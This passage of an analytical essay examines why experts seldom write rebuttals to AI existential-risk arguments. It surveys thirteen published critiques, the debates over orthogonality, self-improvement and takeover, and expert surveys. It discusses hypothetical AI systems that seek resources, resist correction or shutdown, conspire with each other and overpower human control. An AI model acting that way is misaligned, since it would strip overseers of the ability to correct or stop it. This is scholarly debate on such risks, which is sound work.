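The dispute continued after the reply, whose American edition, *Models of Doom*, includes a response from Meadows and her colleagues. In 2008 Graham Turner compared the model with three decades of data in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* and found that events had followed its standard scenario fairly closely. That scenario does not reach collapse until the twenty-first century, so his comparison could not show whether the forecast of collapse was right.

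### A failed replication that journals turned down

In 2011 the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology published *Feeling the Future*, in which Daryl Bem of Cornell University reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Eight of the experiments gave statistically significant evidence that people can respond to events that haven't happened yet. In one, students were better at recalling words they practised only after the memory test.

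Thousands of psychologists were qualified to judge Bem's claim. The first reply, a statistical critique by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues, appeared in the same issue of the journal as Bem's paper. Repeating an experiment took longer, but Bem had made his materials available, and the psychologists Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French each repeated the memory experiment with 50 people and found no effect.

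The journal did not publish replications, so it declined to consider their paper. French wrote in the Guardian in 2012 that two more journals also turned the paper down without review, and that a fourth rejected it after one of its two referees, who turned out to be Bem, raised objections. PLOS ONE published it in March 2012. Someone who searched the journals in 2011 would have found no report of this failed replication, although it was already finished.

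The three persisted even though the first journal's policy had made any academic reward very uncertain. Later in 2012, that journal did publish failed replications by Jeff Galak and colleagues with more than 3,000 participants. Bem and others responded in 2015 with an analysis of 90 experiments that they said supported the effect. Most psychologists still reject the effect, and many came to see the affair as a sign that their usual methods let false results through.

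### Why some answers came sooner

| Claim | Time to a detailed objection | What the critics had to do | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mochizuki's proof | Weeks for a late theorem, six years for the central step | Learn a new theory from hundreds of pages | Two prominent number theorists |
| Deolalikar's proof | Days | Check one part of a manuscript in a familiar field | Volunteers working in public |
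| *The Limits to Growth* | About a year | Re-run and alter a computer model | A salaried research unit |
| Bem's experiments | None for the statistics, about a year for the published replication | Repeat a short experiment | Three psychologists |

All four claims were famous, so fame alone can't explain the differences. The effort needed to check each claim fits them better. That effort depends more on how much a critic must learn before she can test any part of a text than on the text's length. Mochizuki's readers had to learn his theory first, whereas Deolalikar's could use what they already knew.

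Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge, a mathematician, released a proof in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code, and that two organisations certified it about a day later. The proof's length mattered little because a computer could check it without anyone first having to understand the whole proof. An AI risk argument can't be checked this way because its premises are claims about how future systems and people will behave.

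It is hard to tell from these cases whether refutations came late because each expert was waiting for someone else to write one. The six-year delay over Mochizuki's proof is consistent with this kind of waiting, which game theorists call a war of attrition, but the task was so large that most experts would probably have stayed away even if they had known that nobody else would do it. The clearest sign that mathematicians relied on each other came after 2018, when many stopped examining the proof because an objection existed.

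An AI risk argument is much easier to understand than IUT. A critic can read the five premises in a minute, although answering their defenders takes far longer. The delay over Mochizuki's proof is therefore a poor guide to how long refuting such an argument should take. The Sussex reply, which took a team about a year, is a closer comparison, though a refutation may take longer if nobody organises or pays for the work.

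The dispute over the abc conjecture shows that silence from experts does not establish that they are unable to object, even if it makes this somewhat more likely. At the end of 2017, more than five years after the claimed proof appeared, no critic had publicly identified a fatal step in its main argument, and an observer might have inferred that the doubters had no real objection. Seven months later, Scholze and Stix published an objection that most of the field found convincing.

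### The cases that nobody remembers

These four disputes are well known because critics eventually wrote memorable refutations. If we choose our examples from famous refutations, every claim we examine will be one that was eventually answered.

A disputed claim that goes unrefuted can also turn out to be right. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a German schoolteacher and radio engineer, published a solution to a problem about number systems that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. Number theorists believed his proof had a serious gap and largely ignored it, and Heegner died in 1965. Harold Stark, who had meanwhile solved the problem himself, went back to the paper and showed in *On the "Gap" in a Theorem of Heegner* (1969) that the gap was minor. Nobody had refuted Heegner's central argument in those 17 years because it was sound. But his critics, like Mochizuki's, had little reason to spend months on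 a difficult paper they expected to be wrong, so both disputes would have looked much the same to an outsider while they were going on.

We can't judge from one example how often disputed claims are vindicated. A fair search would list claims when people first make them, such as every proof of a famous conjecture posted in a given year, and follow all of them whether or not they became well known. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept something close to such a list for P and NP, with more than a hundred claimed solutions. Dozens conclude that P equals NP and dozens that it does not, so dozens must be wrong either way. Many of them never drew a published refutation, probably because experts had seen so many failed attempts that they didn't read new ones closely. But most of these authors were little known, whereas some of the people who make AI risk arguments are among the most cited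 scientists in the world.

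## Published rebuttals of AI risk arguments and who wrote them

Swoboda and colleagues named only one scholarly article that develops a systematic case against the AI risk argument. The list gets longer if we include work published since 2022 and count essays, forum posts and book reviews as well as journal articles. Each of the thirteen critiques below argues at length against a premise, or an assumption behind several premises. They are well-known examples, not a complete count, so they are better evidence of who writes critiques than of how many exist. The list excludes contest entries and commissioned reviews because the effect of payment is a separate question.

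### Thirteen critiques

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on a blog they shared. Hanson argued that innovation comes from many small steps by many people, so no single AI project would get far ahead of the others. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could consist of many specialised services, without any single system pursuing its own goals.

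Philosophers wrote five of the thirteen rebuttals. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that AI systems could improve themselves as fast as the argument requires. The other three question the idea that almost any goal would lead a capable system to seek resources and protect itself. *Instrumental divergence* (Gallow, 2024) uses decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do, and concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support for predictions of catastrophe. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin) argues that the idea depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts of promotion don't support it.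 *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that a rational agent need not try to keep its present goals.

Other critics work on AI or write about it. Grace's list of gaps covers the whole argument for AI risk. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that developers can inspect and adjust every part of a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), doubt that a hostile system could do without people. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman points out in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023) that every self-reinforcing process in Earth's history has so far hit some limit. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change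 society over decades, as electricity did, and that this leaves time to keep it under control.

Other rebuttals appear in reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. In *More Was Possible*, one of the more detailed reviews, Clara Collier objects that the book's case depends on a sudden jump in AI abilities, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares do little to defend.

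| Critique | Author's position and known support | Where it appeared | Main target | Long reply from a defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2008 | Economics professor | Shared blog | Fast self-improvement | Yes |
| Drexler, 2019 | Researcher at an Oxford institute that studied existential risk | Institute report | A single system with its own goals | Yes |
| Müller and Cannon, 2021 | Philosophers at Eindhoven | *Ratio* | Goals independent of intelligence | Yes |
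| Grace, 2022 | Researcher at AI Impacts | AI Impacts website | Several premises | Yes |
| Thorstad, 2022 (journal version 2024) | Philosopher, at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and then Vanderbilt | *Philosophical Studies* | Fast self-improvement | In part |
| Richards and colleagues, 2023 | Computer scientists at universities and Google | *Noema* magazine | AI's ability to overpower people | Yes |
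| *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, 2023 | Software entrepreneur | LessWrong | Fast self-improvement | – |
| Belrose and Pope, 2023 | AI researchers | Their own website | Difficulty of controlling AI | Yes |
| Gallow, 2024 | Philosopher, with a fellowship from the Center for AI Safety | *Philosophical Studies* | Common intermediate goals | – |
| Sharadin, 2024 | Philosopher at Hong Kong | *Philosophical Studies* | Common intermediate goals | – |
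| Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025 | Philosophers, in a project of the Future Impact Group and the Global Priorities Institute | *Philosophical Studies* | Goal preservation | – |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Computer scientists at Princeton | Essay for Columbia's Knight Institute | Speed of change and loss of control | Yes |
| Collier, 2025 | Magazine editor | *Asterisk* magazine | Sudden jump in abilities | Yes |

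A dash means no long reply is widely known, though lesser-known ones may exist. Yudkowsky answered Hanson at length. The AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Steven Byrnes answered Drexler and the Belrose and Pope essay, respectively. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, and MIRI's Max Harms replied to Collier. Swoboda and colleagues answered the main argument of the *Noema* essay.

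Defenders replied in detail to seven of the eight critiques published outside journals, but to only one of the five in philosophy journals, or two if we count a partial reply. Perhaps defenders read forums and magazines more than journals. Müller and Cannon may have expected this, because when their article came out, one of them posted a summary on LessWrong, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, hoping readers there would catch anything the two had missed.

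### Can a superintelligent system keep a stupid goal?

According to the outline given earlier, a capable system will seek resources and resist correction *whatever its final goal*. This claim depends on the assumption that a system can be extremely intelligent and still pursue any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom calls this assumption the orthogonality thesis.

Müller and Cannon accept that a system can combine any amount of intelligence with any goal, if "intelligence" means skill at finding the means to a given goal. But when people say that a superintelligent system would escape human control, they mean a system that surpasses us in virtually every area of thought. Humans think about whether their goals are worth having, so we would expect a system with this general ability to reflect on its goal and perhaps change it.

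A defender could try to use the narrow sense throughout. Müller and Cannon reply that a system with only narrow skill isn't dangerous. A chess program plays brilliantly but can't reason about anything outside the game. To become a threat, it would have to realise that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can consider the wider world in this way wouldn't also consider whether winning at chess matters.

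The mathematician Olle Häggström posted a detailed answer, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), two months after the article appeared. He agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its goal, but says that it would need a standard for judging whether another goal is better, and that its only standard until it changes its goal is the goal itself. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would judge each option by how many paperclips it leads to, and would nearly always keep its goal. He allows for odd exceptions. The maximiser would agree to change its goal if a stronger system threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and promised to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips in return.

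On this view, the system can understand the claim that killing everyone is bad, but will reject it as false because the deaths make no difference by the system's own measure.

Häggström concedes that his answer fails if three disputed claims in moral philosophy are all true: that there are objective moral facts, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that an agent who knows them must act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out, so he treats the possibility as lowering the risk without removing it. He puts the risk over the next hundred years at roughly 10%. If that figure ignored the three claims, a 20% chance that they are all true would lower it to 8%. This calculation assumes that objective morality favours keeping humans alive, which Häggström points out is not certain.

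He also admits that his answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a system can have a fixed final goal that supplies the standard, which is part of the theory he is defending. People still dispute whether real AI systems will have goals of that kind. Even if a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, it doesn't follow that anyone is likely to build one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses defenders of moving from the first claim to the second without justification.

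Critics also disagree about goal preservation. Gallow found that an agent with random desires would tend to preserve them, as Bostrom predicted, whereas Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires this. A sceptic can't simply combine the two papers' arguments, because at most one of them is right on this point.

### Would self-improvement speed up or slow down?

Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He first shows how fast intelligence would have to grow. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it grows that much in less than 18 months.

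Thorstad thinks such growth is implausible, mainly because research gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries. For every billion dollars of research, the American regulator approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but each unit of research effort achieved only an eighteenth as much at the end as at the beginning. Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth gets no faster, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. He adds that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in tasks such as playing chess or forecasting the weather.

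A strong reply is that although research gets harder, a self-improving system also supplies more researchers. Suppose that each doubling of AI ability takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before, but also doubles the amount of research that AI systems do each month. Each doubling then takes 1.5/2, or three-quarters, as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next two take 9 months and just under 7, and in this simple model ability grows without limit within four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much effort as the last, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and growth slows down. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, discusses economic models in which output accelerates in this way even though ideas become harder to find.

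Thorstad knows that some of his opponents build falling research productivity into their models, and he doesn't claim that falling productivity settles the matter by itself. His point about bottlenecks answers them better. A thousand times as many AI researchers will not do a thousand times as much research if they all have to wait for new chips, power stations or the results of slow experiments. Once the amount of research grows more slowly than its difficulty, each doubling takes longer than the last.

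The dispute is about which grows faster, the difficulty of the research or the amount that gets done, and for how long. It is also about how much growth would be dangerous. In the accelerating example, three doublings take 28 months and make the system eight times as capable. That is far short of the thousandfold increase Thorstad has in mind, but it might still be enough to alarm a defender. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis* takes a middle position of this kind, calling the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but arguing that rapid changes large enough to matter for safety are credible.

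### Could a smarter system actually take over?

The last premise in the outline is that a much more intelligent system could defeat human attempts to regain control. Grace doubts that intelligence brings that much power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he can use the discoveries his society has accumulated.

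A system slightly smarter than a person should therefore not be expected to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though they included John von Neumann, one of the century's most brilliant mathematicians. Grace adds that the system would compete with people who have their own AI tools. It would also lack money, legal rights and trust unless people gave them to it.

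Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI system would have a strong reason to keep us alive, because AI systems depend on humans to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. They say it could do without us only if the whole economy were automated, which would take a long time and give people many chances to step in.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered Grace's list point by point, arguing that earlier work had already dealt with her objections or that they disappear if the argument is stated slightly differently. The restated argument is that people want to cure diseases, win elections and beat competitors who also have AI, so they will keep building more capable systems until one system, or a group of them, is strong enough to take over. It therefore doesn't matter whether the first system to surpass humans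 could do so.

A reader of the reply objected that this threshold moves. Fewer than 200 Spanish soldiers began the conquest of the Inca Empire, and a force with modern weapons could have been smaller still. Yet no single soldier can seize a modern state, because everyone else has modern weapons too. Similarly, people might use some AI systems to keep others in check, unless the systems conspired with each other. One of the reply's authors agreed that the reply had not handled this point well. He added that humans might still lose control if one system improved too fast for the rest to keep up, or if people kept legal ownership of the economy while gradually losing the ability to steer it.

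If AI improves slowly, as Thorstad expects, people have time to build defences, and Grace's objection becomes stronger. If it improves very fast, a system might not need to work within human society at all. Defenders of the AI risk argument therefore can't fully answer Grace without taking a position on self-improvement. Grace thought that AI systems might still take power in the long run.

### Who writes critiques, and on whose time

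University academics wrote eight of the thirteen critiques. None of the thirteen came from a salaried writer at a policy institute, unless we count the two Princeton academics who wrote for Columbia. At least one author, Newman, seems to have written entirely on his own time.

More surprisingly, about half of the critiques came from people with a job, fellowship or project in AI safety or the effective altruism movement, whose donors pay for much of the research on AI risk. Thorstad published the first version of his paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which effective altruist donors largely funded. Gallow wrote his while on a fellowship from the Center for AI Safety, which published the best-known public statement on extinction risk. Grace's job was to study such questions. A year before her list appeared, Filan (2021) introduced her in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*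 as someone thinking about the weak points in the arguments.

This fits the low-reward explanation, because a salary or grant paid for much of these people's writing time. But they had already read the arguments, so writing a rebuttal took them less work than it would take an outsider. The pattern may also be partly an illusion, since forums and newsletters connected with AI safety are more likely to pass on criticism from someone their readers know.

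Three of the thirteen rebuttals appeared before 2022, and eight appeared after ChatGPT made the subject famous at the end of that year. The low-reward explanation predicts a rise like this, but so do the other two, so we can't use it to choose among them. Older critiques are also easier to forget, which makes the increase look larger than it was.

The journals are a better clue. Müller and Cannon thank reviewers for two journals, *Analysis* and *Ratio*, which suggests that they submitted their paper to one before the other accepted it in 2021. *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal, published four of the critiques in the table between April 2024 and the end of 2025, one of them in a special issue on superintelligent robots. By then, a philosopher could earn ordinary academic credit for attacking the argument.

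Nothing similar seems to have happened in computer science. The computer scientists in the table published in a magazine, on a website and in a series of essays, rather than in the technical journals and conferences that count most for their careers. So if a lack of credit keeps experts silent, those experts should mostly be machine learning researchers.

People who develop and defend AI risk arguments do so as part of their job more often than people who rebut them. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worked directly on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, plausibly between 200 and 1,000. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, put the number at about 1,100 in 2025. Most of them do technical or policy research and rarely write about the basic argument, but if 2% of the 1,100 worked on it, that would be 22 full-time jobs. It is hard to name an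 organisation that employs even a few people mainly to look for mistakes in the argument, although AI safety organisations sometimes pay for such work.

A critic may therefore publish an essay written in her spare time and get a long answer from someone who was paid to write it. If she doesn't have time to reply, readers may conclude that she has no reply. The imbalance in jobs is a reason to expect more writing on one side whether or not its argument is sound. The imbalance exists because people who believe humanity is in danger will give money to prevent a catastrophe, while few people would donate to rebut arguments for a danger they think is imaginary.

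### Choosing a target

A critic first has to decide which version of the argument to answer. Around the end of 2023, one sceptic who wanted to reply to a text that people actually accepted asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to name the best single article in favour of a risk above 10% this century. He listed twelve points on which he disagreed with most of the forum's users, and seven on which he agreed with them against other critics. For instance, he expected AI systems to become powerful enough to defeat humanity, but doubted that they would want to.

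The sceptic had thought of answering a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. But Carlsmith had at first put the risk at only 5% by 2070 and later raised his estimate, and the sceptic couldn't tell whether new arguments had changed his mind. One reader replied that there was no single view to attack and suggested picking one person's. An AI safety researcher said he knew of no article that was both comprehensive and up to date, and recommended several shorter ones. Others proposed a survey of AI risks, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, and a list of the main risks that different people have raised.

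The sceptic settled on two posts as the most likely targets, but said he wasn't sure he would write the critique. One argues that AI will probably take over unless people take specific countermeasures. He thought people were extremely likely to take some. Much of his disagreement was therefore about whether people would act, which the post had set aside.

When critics choose which version of the AI risk argument to rebut, defenders may object to the choice. In March 2023 Pope published a long reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky commented that the reply was rather long, asked which part was strongest, and shared another reader's puzzlement that Pope had answered an informal interview instead of more detailed writings. Grace wrote her own outline of the argument without reviewing the literature, which saved her a great deal of reading but left her open to the response that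 earlier work had already filled the gaps. Thorstad put in more effort and went through every detailed reason that one chapter of Bostrom's book gives for expecting fast growth, but defenders who rely on economic models can still say that he should have addressed those models instead.

People who fear AI disagree among themselves about why, so this isn't necessarily evasion. But it makes a rebuttal more work and less valuable. The first expert in the earlier example would have spent 300 hours on a rebuttal if nobody else wrote one. If half the people she hopes to persuade hold a version that her rebuttal doesn't address, an answer is worth only 125 hours to her instead of 250. Adding 100 hours' worth of credit brings the total to 225, which is less than the 300 hours she would spend, so she doesn't write one.

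### What counts as an answer

Careful critiques of AI risk arguments do exist. There were few in the academic literature before 2024, and there still seem to be few in computer science, but the criticism as a whole is scattered rather than scarce. The thirteen critiques appear in philosophy journals, magazines and websites, attack different premises, and sometimes contradict each other. Someone who reads only one kind of publication could easily miss most of them.

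Defenders have not accepted any of these rebuttals as decisive, partly because the two sides expect different things from a rebuttal. Thorstad holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, so he thinks it is enough to show that his opponents haven't provided any. The summary of his 2022 version called their assumptions about growth "implausible", and the 2024 version calls them "undersupported", which is easier to establish. Bengio, who has answered the sceptics' arguments one by one, finds the basic case compelling and expects critics to give him a reason to stop worrying. Häggström says the argument concludes only that there is a risk, so an objection that might be right reduces the risk but doesn't refute the argument.

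An invented example shows how much these standards differ. Suppose each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all five are true is then about 33%. If a critic shows that one premise has only a 40% chance, a sceptic can reasonably say that the argument has failed, because one of its premises is probably false. But the chance that all five are true is still 16%, or about one in six, which would not reassure anyone who fears extinction.

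Müller and Cannon conclude that there is as yet no sound argument that AI threatens our existence, but add that they could be wrong and that the stakes are high enough to make the question worth investigating. A sceptical expert who reads only their conclusion may decide that the arguments have already been answered and that she need not write a rebuttal herself.

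## What experts say about why they have not replied

Some sceptical experts have never encountered the AI risk arguments in any detail, so neither waiting for a colleague's rebuttal nor failing to write their own explains why they haven't replied. Surveys give a rough idea of how many experts are in this position, and a few sceptics have publicly explained why they avoid the subject.

### How many experts know the argument

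The most detailed figures come from Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 replied. Most of those he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the AI safety researchers on a fellowship in Cambridge. Two-thirds of the respondents who gave their occupation were academics, and about one in eleven worked on AI safety.

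Field asked experts how well they knew eight technical terms. The table shows the share who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Meaning | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
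| Instrumental convergence | The claim that very different goals lead an agent to seek the same means, such as resources | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal to build AI around what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many variables depend on their neighbours | 41% | 44% |

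The share of experts who have never met, in any form, the idea of instrumental convergence (premise 2 of the outline given at the start) is probably well below 63%, because people can know an idea without knowing its name. Empirical risk minimisation describes what most machine learning researchers do whenever they train a model, yet 43% of these experts barely recognised the term. And although most of them didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. (According to the survey's abstract, only 21% had heard of the term, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) The 33% who barely knew the alignment problem may be a better guide to how many have missed the whole subject.

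Even so, unfamiliarity could shrink the pool of possible authors a lot. Suppose there are 500 sceptical experts, each with a 1% chance of being keen to write a rebuttal. The chance that none is keen is 0.7%. If only the 21% who know instrumental convergence at least fairly well could start writing now, the pool falls to 105 people and the chance that none is keen rises to 35%. If everyone who knows at least a little about the alignment problem could start, the pool is 335 people and the chance is about 3%. The others could still catch up by reading, but that would raise their *c*.

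Field also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned, and he suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The gap was larger for the claim that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI system, with which 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed, compared with 41% of the rest.

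But the first group was small, about 26 people, and probably included most of the safety researchers, none of whom agreed. Field's percentages imply that there were about eight of them. Without those eight, roughly 4 of the remaining 18 agreed, or 22%, and with so few people the difference from 41% could be chance. Worrying about AI may also lead people to read about it, rather than the reverse. Field gave his respondents a short passage to read, in some cases an argument for concern by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and their opinions hardly changed, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether reading changes opinions.

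The much larger AI Impacts survey gives less support to the idea that scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes a question in the 2023 round about how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The highest option, "a great deal", was chosen by 10.3%. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median chance given for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. Sceptics who learned more might therefore well remain sceptical. However, the question measures how much people have thought about the subject rather than how much they know, and someone can think about it for years without reading Bostrom.

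AI Impacts asks nearly the same questions each time, so the December 2024 round probably included this one. Portfolio reported that round's risk estimates only for the whole sample. It also reported that 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping to spread false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI systems with badly set goals. An expert with time for only one cause outside her research might reasonably choose to work on false information.

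### Reasons that sceptics give

No sceptic seems to have published a full account of why they never wrote a rebuttal. The closest evidence is the reasons researchers give for declining smaller requests, such as a survey or a debate. Researchers may skip a fifteen-minute survey for different reasons than they would have for not spending months on a rebuttal, but what they say gives some idea of how they regard the subject.

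Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored the 2023 invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. This fits the low-reward explanation. Thomas Dietterich declined because of the survey's framing, but he also said that useful answers would require somebody to fund research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit, which fits the same explanation.

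Dietterich also worried that people could use almost any answer to some of the questions to support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and regretted it. He complained that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction, and that such vague talk is dangerous because it draws attention away from urgent problems. Both men were concerned that engaging with the claim lends it respectability. Neither a payment nor a promise that no colleague will reply would remove that concern, so the waiting and low-reward explanations don't account for it as they stand. It is also an odd reason not to write a refutation, because if the talk is dangerous, a good refutation is very valuable, and an expert who thinks so should be more willing than most to write one.

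A sceptic might say that nobody owes a refutation until the other side has described a mechanism. Cathy O'Neil said much the same about Mochizuki's proof. The entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan comes close to this view in an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*. He won't rule out that AI could wipe out humanity, but he compares this to the possibility that aliens land tomorrow, which he says nobody worries about. Kaplan was explaining his view of the risk, not why he hadn't written something longer. Anyone who shares that view could still want what they see as a mistake corrected, since a false alarm can waste money and lead to bad laws. If they don't care about that, their *b* is small and the low-reward explanation applies to them.

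One of Field's respondents gave a different reason. After reading an argument that extrapolates from the growth of computing power, this person compared it to the writings of the futurist Ray Kurzweil and said there were already many essays on why such arguments fail. Someone who believes this thinks colleagues have already written the rebuttals, so they aren't waiting for anyone else to do it. They are still relying on others' work, and they may be wrong about how much of it answers the current arguments.

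| Stated reason | Who gave it | Which explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Emails from strangers asking for more work usually go unanswered | Mitchell | Low reward |
| Careful analysis needs funding | Dietterich | Low reward |
| Taking part helps to spread alarm | Dietterich, van Erven | Neither |
| The risk is too remote to worry about | Kaplan | Low reward, if he also thinks the mistake does little harm |
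| Others have already answered | A respondent to Field | Neither, though it is a form of reliance on others |

None of these experts said they expected a colleague to write the rebuttal. The three researchers who spoke to Scientific American didn't mention academic credit either, although former journal editors cited it when they explained why economists write so few comments. But the researchers were discussing a survey, which nobody would list on a CV, so they had little reason to mention credit.

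### A sceptic who was challenged by name

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has publicly doubted the AI risk arguments for years. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20%, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined. He called such debates a contest for onlookers, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. But he then set out his objections in an open letter, which the magazine *Quillette* published the same month.

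This is roughly what we would expect if a personal request overcomes diffusion of responsibility. Any sceptic can leave a challenge to "the sceptics" for another to answer, but only Pinker could answer a challenge to Pinker. The case is still weak evidence that experts stay silent because they are waiting for others to reply, since Pinker had been stating his objections long before anyone challenged him. He has also been willing to explain himself in private. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Richard Hanania thanks him and Robin Hanson for taking the time to discuss their doubts, though Hanania already knew them both and published the exchange with Pinker himself. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, among whom the academics were more sceptical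 of explosive growth than the staff of AI companies. A conversation takes an expert an hour or two, and somebody else writes it up.

The response to Pinker shows a drawback of replying that the other sceptics didn't mention. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answered Pinker's four arguments one by one. He also revisited doubts Pinker had expressed about language models in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and argued that later models had proved him wrong. Pinker concedes that he underestimated how capable they would become. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because duels are illegal in California. Shapira's podcast *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* then included a segment titled "Does Pinker Owe Us a Debate?"

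A famous professor can put up with this. A younger researcher considering her first article on AI risk may look at the exchange and decide that *c* includes more than 300 hours of work. She may also notice that forecasts about AI go out of date quickly and that people will keep the old ones. But many academics would welcome so much attention.

### Do weak objections mean that there are no strong ones?

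In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell reviewed objections from AI researchers and others to the arguments for concern, and found most of them remarkably poor. One was that pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Another compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Because intelligent people were making these objections, Russell suspected that they were defending their field against an accusation rather than analysing the problem. Bengio similarly complains that sceptics offer him intuitions instead of reasoning. Both complaints assume that the critics would have used a good answer if they had one.

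The best reply is that people mostly hear the objections that take little effort to make. A quip about Mars takes a minute, whereas a careful rebuttal takes months. If one sceptic in 50 could write a sound rebuttal but hasn't found it worth the trouble, all 50 may still offer a quip when a journalist calls. Weak objections will then be plentiful whether or not a strong one is available. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer is 50% confident that some expert has a sound rebuttal. She thinks that only weak objections will appear if nobody has one, and that there is still an 80% chance of this if somebody does. Hearing only weak objections should then lower her confidence to 44%, so Russell's observation is only weak evidence that no expert has a sound rebuttal.

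Russell might object that this treats experts too much like members of the public. Most people would give a poor answer if asked to prove that the Earth goes round the Sun, but that doesn't matter because astronomers can give a good one. Russell was hearing poor answers from the AI experts themselves.

Field's survey weakens this objection. If 70% of academics in machine learning barely recognise the name of premise 2, many of them are in the same position as the public on this question, even though they are experts on the technology. About a third of Field's sample agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI system. That is a poor objection as it stands, because premises 4 and 5 give reasons why switching the system off would fail, but it is a natural one for people who don't know the argument contains those premises. However, if sceptics' bad objections reflect how little they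 have read, their doubts are also less of a reason to think the arguments are mistaken.

Russell's inference has since been partly tested. Eleven of the thirteen detailed critiques described earlier appeared after 2019, so the poor objections he collected were not the best critics would produce. The two sides still dispute whether any of the eleven is good enough.

### Questions that nobody has asked

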